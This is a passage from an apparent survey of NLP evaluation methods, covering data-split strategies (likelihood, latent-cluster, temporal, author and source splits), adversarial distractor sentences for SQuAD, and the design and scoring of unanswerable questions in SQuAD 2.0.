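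A model that scores high on CFQ may still fail on real databases. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) points out that a real database may express a word in the question through an unfamiliar relation or a chain of several relations, a difficulty that CFQ leaves out.

### Training on common items and testing on rare ones

Most datasets have no record of the rules behind each item. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, use a rule that needs only the text. They score each item with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each word or word piece:

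*s*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

The items with the lowest scores go to the test set and the others to the training set. For SNLI, GPT-2 scores only the hypothesis, given the premise and the label. Godbole and Jia either prompt GPT-2 as it is or first fine-tune it on the dataset, which they divide into three parts so that the model never scores an item it was trained on.

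Long texts get low scores simply because they have more words. To control for this, Godbole and Jia also made splits by holding back the least likely items of each length. In SNLI and in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, they kept the labels balanced. In Spider, a text-to-SQL dataset, they made sure that every element of a test query also occurred in training.

The table gives accuracy in percent for splits made with the fine-tuned GPT-2. Godbole and Jia fine-tuned two pretrained models, T5-base and ELECTRA-large, on each training set. In the reversed split, they trained on the rare items and tested on the common ones.

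| Dataset and model | Random split | Likelihood split | Likelihood split, length controlled | Reversed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, T5-base | 78.6 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 83.9 |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 96.7 |
| BoolQ, ELECTRA-large | 85.5 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 85.8 |

The reversed split shows that a difference between training and test data isn't enough to lower the score. Godbole and Jia conclude that the difficulty lies in generalising to rare items. But common items may just be easier, whatever the model has seen in training. On SNLI, accuracy was about 5 points lower on the likelihood split than on a random one for humans and 8 points lower for ELECTRA-large, so much of the model's drop may come from harder or more ambiguous items.

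Spider rates the difficulty of each query, which allows a rough separation of the two explanations. On development data, T5-base scored 80.6% with a random split and 64.8% with a split made by prompting GPT-2. If it had kept its random-split accuracy at each level of difficulty, the larger share of hard queries would have lowered its score only to 77.2%. That larger share therefore explains about 3 of the 16 points lost. The rest could come from rare words, new combinations, or difficulty that the ratings miss.

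Unlike adversarial filtering, likelihood splits don't put the model used to create them at a disadvantage. On Spider, GPT-2, which was used to create the likelihood split, was 9.3 points behind T5-base with a random split and 8.8 points behind with the likelihood split, although the gap was 11.4 points when the split also controlled for length.

A lower score on rare items is weak evidence of any particular shortcut. Some of the SNLI examples that Godbole and Jia examined as errors required knowing what crowd-surfing is, or that Lincoln Logs are a toy. A model that gets these wrong may lack a fact but still reason properly when it has the facts it needs. Godbole and Jia acknowledge that they can't fully explain what makes the splits hard, or guarantee that the training set contains everything the test requires.

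### Holding back a region of a model's own representations

In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) look for gaps that may not be visible in the text. They used two hate speech detection datasets. One has 22,317 Reddit comments labelled as hate or not, and the other, HateXplain, has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab labelled as hateful, offensive or normal.

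They first fine-tuned a language model on the task and took its embedding of each post. They then clustered the embeddings with *k*-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. They built the test set from whole clusters, as far as possible, with 10% of the posts and the same mix of labels as the training set. In the harder version, Closest-Split, they started with the cluster farthest from all the others and added its nearest neighbours until the test set was full, which left a single connected region out of training.

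Four models had F1 scores of about 82% for the hate class on random splits of the Reddit data, but mostly between 0 and 25% on Closest-Split. On HateXplain, F1 fell by around 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below.

Züfle and colleagues tested whether models did poorly on these splits because the remaining training data were inadequate for learning the task. They had set aside a random tenth of the posts at the start, and models trained on the Closest-Split training set of HateXplain did about as well on these posts as models trained on a random split. The splits were also hard for models other than the one that produced the embeddings, though slightly less so.

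No single property of the text explained the difficulty. On HateXplain, the drop was larger when training and test posts shared fewer words (a correlation of −0.51), but word overlap had no significant effect on Reddit. The number of hate-keyword categories that were under-represented in training correlated significantly with the drop on both datasets, at 0.47 on Reddit and 0.32 on HateXplain. Even the Reddit correlation accounts for only 22% of the variation in the drop.

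The way the clusters form suggests another explanation. Fine-tuning moves posts with different labels apart, so if a compact region still contains every label in the usual proportions, the model probably could not tell the labels apart there. In a plot of one HateXplain split, the test posts form a pocket between the normal and the hateful ones, which is consistent with this explanation. Such posts may be ambiguous or mislabelled, as many of the items left by adversarial filtering seem to be. Comparing how far human annotators agree on these posts and on the others would help to test this. Züfle and colleagues describe the splits as close to a worst case and expect them to underestimate performance in real use.

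### Training on the biased items

Many researchers try to filter items with artifacts out of the training data, for example with AFLite. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue that filtering never removes every artifact and that the subtle ones that remain are harder to study. They propose instead to train models only on *biased* items, where the artifacts point to the right answer, and to test them only on the exceptions. To do this, they drop the exceptions from the original training set and the biased items from the original test set.

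They tried three ways to find the exceptions, each with a small RoBERTa model:

- **Hard to learn:** items whose correct label gets a low average probability over the course of training.
- **Partial input:** the same measure for a partial-input baseline.
- **Minority label:** items whose label differs from the most common one in their cluster, after grouping all items by their embeddings.

The table gives the accuracy of a larger RoBERTa model, in percent, with exceptions found by the minority-label method. QQP is a dataset of question pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. (The bottom row's figures for the original tests are averages over all three methods.)

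| Training data | MultiNLI, original test | MultiNLI, exceptions | QQP, original test | QQP, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 90.4 | 71.9 | 92.0 | 73.5 |
| Random subset, as large as the biased one | 90.3 | 71.9 | 91.6 | 71.8 |
| Biased items only | 88.4 | 50.5 | 88.3 | 31.3 |

This design separates two effects that the likelihood splits combine. The fall from 90.4% to 71.9% on MultiNLI could mean the exceptions are harder. The further fall to 50.5% must come from the training data, because the test items are the same, and the random subset shows that the smaller training set isn't the cause. On QQP, the final score is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was applying a rule that gave the wrong answer for most exceptions.

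The effect also appeared on HANS, a test that other researchers had made by hand. On its pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, accuracy was 56.5% after training on all of MultiNLI and 2.9% after training on the biased items.

It is debatable whether this is a fair test. Once the minority labels are gone, every training item in a MultiNLI or QQP cluster has the same label, so cluster membership predicts the label perfectly and training never penalises a model for using it. The experiment therefore shows that models take a shortcut that never fails in training, which is weaker evidence of how much they rely on it in the full dataset. Reif and Schwartz reply that biased items still contain the information needed to learn the task, and that researchers could leave in a few exceptions.

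Putting back 20% of the exceptions closed about half of the gap, but adding more helped much less, and even 70% did not bring accuracy back to the level of the full training set. On the biased MultiNLI data without any exceptions, two existing methods for reducing reliance on artifacts raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 50.7% and 51.4%.

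## Splits that resemble deployment

A split designed to make a shortcut fail shows how a model performs when that happens, but not how often it will happen in use. People deploying a model usually need an estimate of its score on data collected later, from other people or from another source. Researchers disagree about which way of splitting existing data gives the best estimate.

### Standard and random splits

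Many datasets come with a *standard split*, a fixed division into training and test data that everyone uses so that results are comparable. For example, the standard split for part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, uses *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled collection. Sections 0 to 18 are for training and sections 22 to 24 are for testing.

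In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) suspected that years of competition on one split had favored taggers that happened to suit it. They tried to rerun nine taggers, each reported as the best of its time, and succeeded with six. On the standard split, the six ranked in the same order as in the published results, and every difference between them was statistically significant.

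They then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits of the same sentences. Most of the ranking held up, but the Stanford tagger's lead over an older tagger, LAPOS, did not. The Stanford tagger had scored 97.35% to LAPOS's 97.22% on the standard split, but it was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits and scored lower on two.

Some of those failures may come from the stricter significance threshold that Gorman and Bedrick used on the random splits to allow for running 20 tests. But on a relabelled version of much of the same data, the Stanford tagger scored lower than LAPOS on 14 of 20 random splits, so its lead was probably not a real improvement. Gorman and Bedrick recommend that anyone claiming a new record also test the system on several random splits.

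Accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick think this is because they assigned sentences to the random splits individually. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and once in the test set. A random split would spread that article's sentences over both sets, so more of the test vocabulary would appear in training. This overlap matters little when comparing two taggers, but it makes accuracy on a random split a poor estimate of accuracy on next year's articles.

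### Biased splits compared with new data

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that standard and random splits both give estimates that are too optimistic. They tested this on seven tasks:

- part-of-speech tagging
- two *probing* tasks, which test what a simple classifier can learn from BERT's representation of a sentence: which of a set of words it contains, and whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words
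- writing a headline from the first sentence of a news article
- *quality estimation*, predicting how much editing a machine translation needs
- predicting the emoji in a tweet
- sorting headlines by type of news

Each task also had a new sample that users would expect a model to handle. This was the most recent part of the data for headline writing, emoji prediction and news classification. The new sample came from the Xinhua news agency for the tagger, from Project Gutenberg books for the probing tasks, and from a second test set for quality estimation.

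They compared these samples with the standard split, where one existed, and with three other kinds of split. One was random. Another put the longest sentences, about 10% of the data, in the test set. The third was an adversarial split, meant to maximise the *Wasserstein distance* between training and test data. This distance measures how much work it would take to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much has to move and how far. Finding the split with the greatest distance would take too long, so the researchers used an approximation:

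1. Compute Wasserstein distances between items and store the items in a *ball tree*, an index that makes it quick to find an item's nearest neighbours.
2. Pick a random item as the centre of the test set.
3. Move that item and its *k* nearest neighbours into the test set, and train on the rest.
4. Repeat with other centres and average the results of five runs.

Each run holds out one compact region of the data. The region's centre is random, so the region may not be the one that differs most from the rest of the data.

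To compare scores across different samples, Søgaard and colleagues used the error reduction,

*r* = (*p*ₛ − *p*ᵦ) / (1 − *p*ᵦ),

where *p*ₛ is the model's score and *p*ᵦ is the score of random guessing. If guessing gets 50% right, an error reduction of 0.8 means an accuracy of 90%. The headline task uses copying the input sentence as its baseline instead of guessing. The quality estimation row gives the root mean squared error, so lower is better there.

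| Task | Standard | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Probing, which word | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Probing, swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline writing | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Quality estimation (error) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
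| Emoji prediction | | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News sorting | | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The random split overestimated performance on all seven tasks. The length-based split did so on five and the adversarial split on four, even though both were meant to be hard.

Søgaard and colleagues summarise each split by the mean squared difference between its scores and those on the new samples. They report 0.030 for the random split, 0.015 for the length-based one and 0.011 for the adversarial one. Recomputing these from the rounded scores gives nearly the same values, but also shows that they depend heavily on a few tasks.

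| Tasks included | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Without the two probing tasks | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Without probing and quality estimation | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

About 96% of the adversarial split's advantage over the random split comes from the two probing tasks. Without them, the two splits are nearly equal, and the length-based split is worse than both. If quality estimation is also left out, because its scores are on a different scale, the random split is the best of the three. The adversarial split was still closer than the random one on five of the seven tasks, so its advantage is real, but it is small outside the probing tasks.

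The 0.179 printed for standard splits can't be a mean squared difference. The five listed scores give a mean squared difference of 0.050, compared with 0.042 for the random split on the same tasks. Their mean absolute difference is 0.179, so the researchers probably printed that by mistake. Standard splits were therefore about as accurate as random ones, not six times worse.

Two test sets can also produce similarly low scores for different reasons. On the task of identifying which word a sentence contains, the score was 0.232 on the length-based split and 0.279 on the new sample. A single word may be harder to detect in a long sentence, while the Gutenberg books in the new sample may differ from the original books in vocabulary or style. The score was 0.554 when the held-out sentence lengths were chosen at random instead of being the longest, which is no lower than on an ordinary random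 split.

The choice of test data also changed which version of the tagger scored higher. Removing the tagger's last layer, which helps it choose a consistent sequence of tags, lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the Xinhua articles. Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independently collected test sets or, where that isn't possible, several biased splits instead of random ones.

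### The same comparison in 19 languages

In *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, Liu and Dorr (2024) came to favour random splits. They studied morphological segmentation, or dividing a word into its smallest meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". Their data covered 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered, with as few as 595 words for Hupa.

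For each language, they set aside between 10% and 50% of the words as a new sample and divided the rest nine to one into a training set and an evaluation set. They did both steps in two ways, randomly and adversarially. The adversarial splits maximised the Wasserstein distance between the word parts on each side. The table gives the average F1 of their best model, a conditional random field that labels each letter by its position in a word part.

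| How they drew the new sample | How they split the other words | F1 on evaluation set | F1 on new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly | Randomly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Randomly | Adversarially | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Adversarially | Randomly | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adversarially | Adversarially | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The other three models followed the same pattern. When the new sample was random, the random split predicted the score almost exactly, as expected, because both sets of words were random draws from one list, while the adversarial split underestimated it. When the new sample was adversarial, both splits overestimated the score, the random one by an average of 0.15 across the four models and the adversarial one by 0.09.

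Liu and Dorr prefer random splits partly because models trained on them scored higher on the new words. That supports training on representative data, but it is weak evidence about which split gives the better estimate. Researchers can use one split to estimate a score and then train the final model on all the data.

Liu and Dorr also found that the ranking of the four models was more stable with random splits than with adversarial ones. When the new sample was random, the ranking on the evaluation set matched the ranking on the new sample in 91.5% of cases with random splits and 90.3% with adversarial splits. When the new sample was adversarial, the figures were 78.7% and 75.8%. The differences between the two kinds of split are small, and all the "new" words came from the same source as the training words, a limitation they acknowledge. The results therefore don't show which split best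 predicts performance on words collected later or elsewhere.

### Splitting by time

When items have dates, researchers can train a model on the earlier ones and test it on the later ones. This resembles deployment, where a model has to handle text written after its training data.

Søgaard and colleagues measured the effect of time on headline writing. They trained three identical models on similar amounts of news and tested them on articles from 2004. They scored the headlines with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a generated headline shares with the real one.

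| Training data | ROUGE-1 on 2004 articles |
|---|---|
| None (copying the input sentence) | 0.302 |
| 1994–1998 | 0.346 |
| 1999–2003 | 0.413 |
| Random half of 1994–2003 | 0.409 |

The model lost more than half of its lead over copying when it was trained on the older articles. Part of the loss may come from changes in convention, which have little to do with skill at summarising. For example, newspapers increasingly wrote "US" instead of "U.S.", and the model trained on newer articles did the same more often. The experiment also suggests that the gap between training and test dates should match the one expected in use. If people will use a model for five years, testing it on the month after its training data ends could make it look better than it is.

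One temporal split may not be enough to show whether a random split inflates scores. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use* (2026) compares random and temporal splits for models that predict clicks, a task outside language. For one test date, the random split raised the AUC of all three models by about 0.014. For another, the differences ranged from −0.0009 to 0.0008, so testing on that date alone would have made random splits look harmless.

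Splitting by date also does not remove near-copies or repeated items. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), on predicting how posts and papers spread, reports that in all four of its datasets, every item in the test period was also in the training period. The overlap was deliberate, because an item can keep spreading for a long time and a real system would already have data on it. On one of the datasets, every method still scored better with a random split than with the temporal one.

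### Splitting by author

Writers have habits, so a model can sometimes predict a text's label by recognising who wrote it. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found an extreme case in a popular set of tweets labelled sexist, racist or neither. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. According to the researchers, a program that could only recognise those two users, and labelled everything else as harmless, would have an F1 of 87%.

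Arango and colleagues retested two methods with published F1 scores of 93% and 94%. In both, test data had affected training. One used word representations learned from the whole dataset, and in the other the hateful tweets had been duplicated before splitting, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. They corrected these mistakes, then made new splits in which no author had tweets in both sets. They also tested the methods on a separate collection of tweets from the SemEval 2019 competition. The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over the classes.

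| Test | Decision trees on learned word vectors | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Published procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Mistakes corrected, random split | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No shared authors | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| SemEval tweets | 47.5 | 47.2 |

Scores on the author split were much closer to the SemEval scores than those on the random split, which were too high by 26 points for one method and 32 for the other. The comparison is rough because the scores in the top two rows are averaged over three classes, while those in the bottom two come from classifying tweets only as hateful or not.

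The drop from the random split to the author split probably overstates how much the models relied on recognising authors. At least 85% of each class had to stay in the training set, so nearly all the racist tweets available for training came from one person, and a model could hardly learn a general idea of racism from them. The author split also changed the proportion of hateful tweets. The published precision and recall imply that about half of the test tweets were hateful, compared with a third of the dataset.

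Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, show that splitting by author instead of by time can reverse a conclusion. Their data are video diaries that people from a World Trade Center health programme recorded for up to 90 days. The task is to predict from a diary's transcript how severe the person's post-traumatic stress symptoms were that day, on a scale from 1 to 5. For one experiment, they trained the same kind of model on three different splits of data from 20 people. The baseline always predicts the average severity in the training set.

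| Test set | Model's average error | Baseline's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random diary entries | 0.520 | 0.660 |
| People not in the training set | 0.757 | 0.619 |
| Later days, same people | 0.455 | 0.598 |

The model beat the baseline on later days but did worse than the baseline on new people, possibly because 20 people were too few to learn from. In an experiment with all 238 participants, models that used the diaries beat the baseline on new people too.

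Ganesan and colleagues also separated differences between people from changes within one person. On later days, the correlation between predicted and actual averages across people was 0.962, but the average correlation for day-to-day changes within a person was only 0.297. The model had mostly learned who tends to have severe symptoms. That could help a clinic decide which current patients need the most care, but it would be a shortcut if the clinic wanted to know when a patient was getting worse.

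*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) made author splits part of a benchmark for distribution shifts that occur in practice. One of its tasks is to predict the star rating of an Amazon review. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) lists 5,008 reviewers in the training set and 1,334 each in the validation and test sets. These add up to all 7,676 reviewers, so nobody is in more than one set. WILDS scores a model by its accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, which reveals poor performance on some reviewers that a good average can hide. For a task on toxic comments, it instead uses the lowest accuracy among eight demographic groups.

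### Splitting by source

A source split tests a model on items from a different newspaper, website or collection, such as the SemEval tweets. Another experiment by Arango and colleagues shows why separating authors may not be enough.

They tried to repair the original dataset by allowing each user at most 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets by other people from a second collection. This helped to some extent, since F1 on SemEval's hateful tweets rose from about 21% for both methods to 52.8% and 62.3%, with half as much training data. But the author split now overestimated performance on SemEval. With no shared authors between training and test, the two methods scored 78.4% and 75.8%, which was 27 and 22 points above their SemEval scores of 51.6% and 54.1%.

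Some of this gap may come from how they combined the collections. All of the roughly 1,430 added tweets were hateful, while every harmless tweet came from the original dataset. A model could therefore label a tweet correctly by detecting which collection it came from, and an author split does not prevent that. Holding out a whole collection would remove the cue, but only if each collection contains both kinds of tweet.

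### What to find out about deployment

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. To choose one, researchers need to know whether the model will be used on data from the same people and sources it was trained on, how long it will run before retraining, and what information will be available for each prediction.

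The first of these can decide whether a model is worth using. Suppose a share *q* of future diary entries come from people in the training set and the rest from new people. With the errors from the 20-person experiment, the model beats the baseline if

0.455*q* + 0.757(1 − *q*) < 0.598*q* + 0.619(1 − *q*),

which means *q* has to be above about 49%. A clinic with mostly returning patients might gain from the model, while one with mostly new patients would do better to use the average.

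Researchers also need to know how common each kind of item will be in deployment. *HateDay* (2024) tested hate speech detectors on a random sample of one day's Twitter posts and found that academic test sets had greatly overestimated their performance. A major reason was that the sample contained many offensive posts that were not hate speech but that the detectors scored as highly hateful. Re-splitting a dataset with few such posts would not have revealed the problem.

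No split can remove test items from a model's pretraining data, so some researchers use tests written after those data end.

If a system is already deployed, labelling a random sample of its inputs avoids much of the guesswork about what real inputs look like. With 400 items and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 4 points, smaller than many of the accuracy gaps between splits. Rare categories require larger samples. If 1% of posts were hateful, a random sample of 400 would contain about four of them, too few to estimate what share a detector misses.

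## Adding questions that have no answer

Selecting and re-splitting keep the original questions, so they can't expose a shortcut that works on all of them. If every question in a reading test has its answer somewhere in the passage, a model can return the phrase that best matches the question without checking that the passage supports it. For a question about when a treaty took effect, it can return the only date near the word "treaty". This shortcut fails if the passage mentions the treaty and a date but not when the treaty took effect. Researchers therefore add questions that the passage doesn't answer, for which the right response is *abstention*, or declining to answer.

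### Distractor sentences

An earlier experiment added text instead of questions. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, worked with SQuAD, which has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a phrase in its paragraph. They added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", they made the sentence as follows:

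1. Change the question so that it asks about something else, by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here, "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Turn both into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
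4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar separately, and have others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

In the main experiment, they tried every approved version on a model and kept the one that led to its worst answer. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with an accepted answer. The average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4, while people's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5.

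Part of both drops comes from keeping the worst of up to five results, since even people may make one mistake when they see the same paragraph five times. With a single approved sentence chosen at random, the models averaged 46.6, a drop of about 29 points, and people scored 89.2, a drop of about 3.

The errors are also consistent with the shortcut. Jia and Liang examined four models in detail, and in 96.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the new answer came from the added sentence. For people, the figure was 27.3%. One of the models, BiDAF Ensemble, more often stayed right when the question was short. When one word of a short question is changed, the added sentence has few other words in common with the question, so it is a weaker match.

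Adding ten words chosen by a search, without regard for grammar, reduced the average F1 of the four models to 6.7. This result is weaker evidence of the shortcut because the gibberish is unlike anything in the training data and Jia and Liang didn't test people on it.

They then retrained one model with added sentences in its training data. Its F1 on the altered paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the added sentence at the start of each paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

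### SQuAD 2.0

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) identified one root cause of the problem as the guarantee that every question has an answer. They added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD to create SQuAD 2.0.

Each new question had to be relevant to the paragraph, because otherwise a model could identify it as unanswerable by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. If a question asks for a company and the paragraph names none, a model can abstain without understanding the question or the paragraph.

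Crowdworkers wrote up to five such questions per paragraph, with the existing SQuAD questions shown as inspiration. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't give the name, but a careless reader might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of the new questions by what made them unanswerable.

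| Type | Share | Passage | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 9% | Several hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations | Which pharmacy functions have never been outsourced? |
| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread | Whose extinction made rainforests decline? |
| Swapped name, number or date | 21% | Gives a sea-level projection from a third report | What did the fourth report project? |
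| Mutual exclusion | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers | What did it give away unconditionally? |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Troops left a city, then returned and held it | After which battle did they leave for good? |
| Other missing information | 24% | A bacterium caused the Black Death | Who discovered the bacterium? |
| Answerable after all | 7% | | |

Many of these questions differ from an answerable one by a word or two, much like the expert edits in contrast sets.

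The models in the study estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained if that probability exceeded a threshold. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each model its best F1 on the development set. The best model, DocQA with ELMo word representations, scored 66.3 F1 on the test set. People scored 89.5, taking the majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question.

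The same kind of model had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD, but the 20-point difference doesn't measure how much it had relied on the shortcut. Deciding whether a question has an answer is an extra task, and a model could do badly at it even if it hadn't used the shortcut before. Jia and Liang's added sentences are better evidence about the older models, because adding them didn't change the task.

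### How the scoring treats abstention

On an unanswerable question, SQuAD 2.0 gives 100 for abstaining and 0 for any answer. On an answerable one, abstaining earns 0. The test set has 8,862 questions, of which 4,332, or 48.9%, are unanswerable. The total score is therefore

F1 = 0.489*A* + 0.511*B*,

where *A* is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains and *B* is its F1 on the answerable ones. The table applies this to four imaginary systems.

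| System | *A* | *B* | Total F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 100 | 0 | 48.9 |
| Never abstains | 0 | 85.8 | 43.9 |
| Often answers when it should abstain | 46 | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| Often abstains when it should answer | 100 | 34 | 66.3 |

A program that never reads the passage would thus score higher than a system that answers well but never abstains. The last two systems have the same total score as the best model in the study, but opposite faults. The system in the third row *over-answers*, giving answers where none exist, while the one in the fourth row *over-abstains*, declining questions that have an answer. Telling them apart requires separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions.

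The best threshold also depends on the scoring. Suppose a question has no answer with probability *p*, and the model would earn an average F1 of *a* (as a fraction) if it does have one. Abstaining earns *p* on average and answering earns (1 − *p*)*a*, so the model should abstain if

*p* > *a* / (1 + *a*).

With *a* = 0.858, the threshold is about 0.46. This assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. They may not be, because only a third of the training questions were unanswerable, compared with half in the development and test sets. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is one reason tuning the threshold worked slightly better than taking the most probable response. For the same reason, a threshold tuned on SQuAD 2.0 may make a model abstain too often in a service where nearly every question has an answer.

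### Questions made by a program

Writing unanswerable questions by hand is expensive, so Rajpurkar and colleagues tested two cheaper methods. The first paired each question with a different paragraph that used similar words and came from the same article. The second edited existing questions with the swaps from the first step of Jia and Liang's procedure. They trained and tested models on each kind of question, using the same articles and roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable test questions. The table gives F1 on the development data.

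| Model | Other paragraph | Swapped words | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

Every model scored at least 14 points lower on the human-written questions. Wrong labels explain only a small part of this gap. If unanswerable questions make up half of the data and 7% of them do have an answer, a perfect reader would lose about 3.5 points.

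The other paragraphs were often not very relevant to the question, and using only a few fixed kinds of swap probably leaves a pattern that a model can learn. A high score after training on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model checks whether the text supports an answer.

Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, found a more extreme case. They trained the language model T5-XL to answer questions paired with relevant passages and to respond "unanswerable" when the passage was random. The model abstained on 98.0% of new questions with random passages, but on only 1.1% when the passage discussed the question's subject without answering it. It had probably learned to abstain only when the passage was about something else, which rarely happens when a search engine supplies the passage.

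### Shortcuts in the unanswerable questions

Scores on SQuAD 2.0 rose quickly. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) cites a 2019 system built on BERT with an F1 of 83. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models had overtaken people on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, but that the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions, which come from real searches, remained difficult.

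The way workers wrote the questions may help to explain the difference. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, examined 230 unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 and 73 from QuAC, a set of dialogues in which the person asking couldn't see the passage. In QuAC, 71.2% asked for information that the passage could plausibly have contained but didn't, compared with 16.1% in SQuAD 2.0. Another 21.3% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions rested on a premise that the passage contradicts, and 21.3% were nonsensical combinations of names and terms. People would be unlikely to ask some of these questions without knowing the passage well. Yatskar also judged 10.9% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions to be answerable, a little more than Rajpurkar and colleagues did.

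A model can therefore do well on SQuAD 2.0 and still fail on simpler questions. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested this with short sentences from a collection of news events. If the sentence is "John was born in New York", then "Where did John marry?" would be a *competitive* question because the sentence contains a place, while "When was John born?" would be non-competitive because the sentence contains no time. They trained the large version of BERT on SQuAD 2.0, once directly and once after training it on MultiNLI, whose "neutral" label also means that the text doesn't provide the answer. The table gives F1, which for unanswerable questions is the percentage on which the model abstained.

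| Test questions | SQuAD 2.0 only | MultiNLI, then SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 development set | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| News events, answerable | 62.4 | 71.7 |
| News events, competitive | 20.8 | 46.4 |
| News events, non-competitive | 28.5 | 75.6 |

When trained on SQuAD 2.0 alone, the model over-answered on more than two thirds of even the non-competitive questions. One possible reason is that SQuAD 2.0 required its unanswerable questions to have a plausible wrong answer in the passage. This made the questions harder, but it also left few training questions for which the passage had no phrase of the right type. Part of the drop may also come from other differences in the new test, such as its single-sentence passages and awkward wording ("Where is the loss?").

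When Abdumalikov and colleagues added SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to the random pairings in their training data, abstention on the related passages rose from 1.1% to 99.9%. The random passages may have supplied the easy cases that SQuAD 2.0 lacks. However, this comparison covers only unanswerable questions, so a model that abstained too readily would also have done well.

Tran and colleagues tested whether models abstain too often by adding distractor sentences to the passages of answerable questions. They tested models trained on either the original SQuAD or SQuAD 2.0. For RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0, the added sentence changed 20.5% of all answers from right to "unanswerable" and another 8.0% from right to wrong. RoBERTa trained on the original SQuAD couldn't abstain, and 24.5% of its answers changed from right to wrong.

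The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 58.0 under attack, compared with 70.5 for the other model. When Tran and colleagues forced the SQuAD 2.0 model to answer, it scored 75.1. Training on unanswerable questions had therefore made it somewhat better at resisting distractors, but its tendency to abstain hid the improvement.

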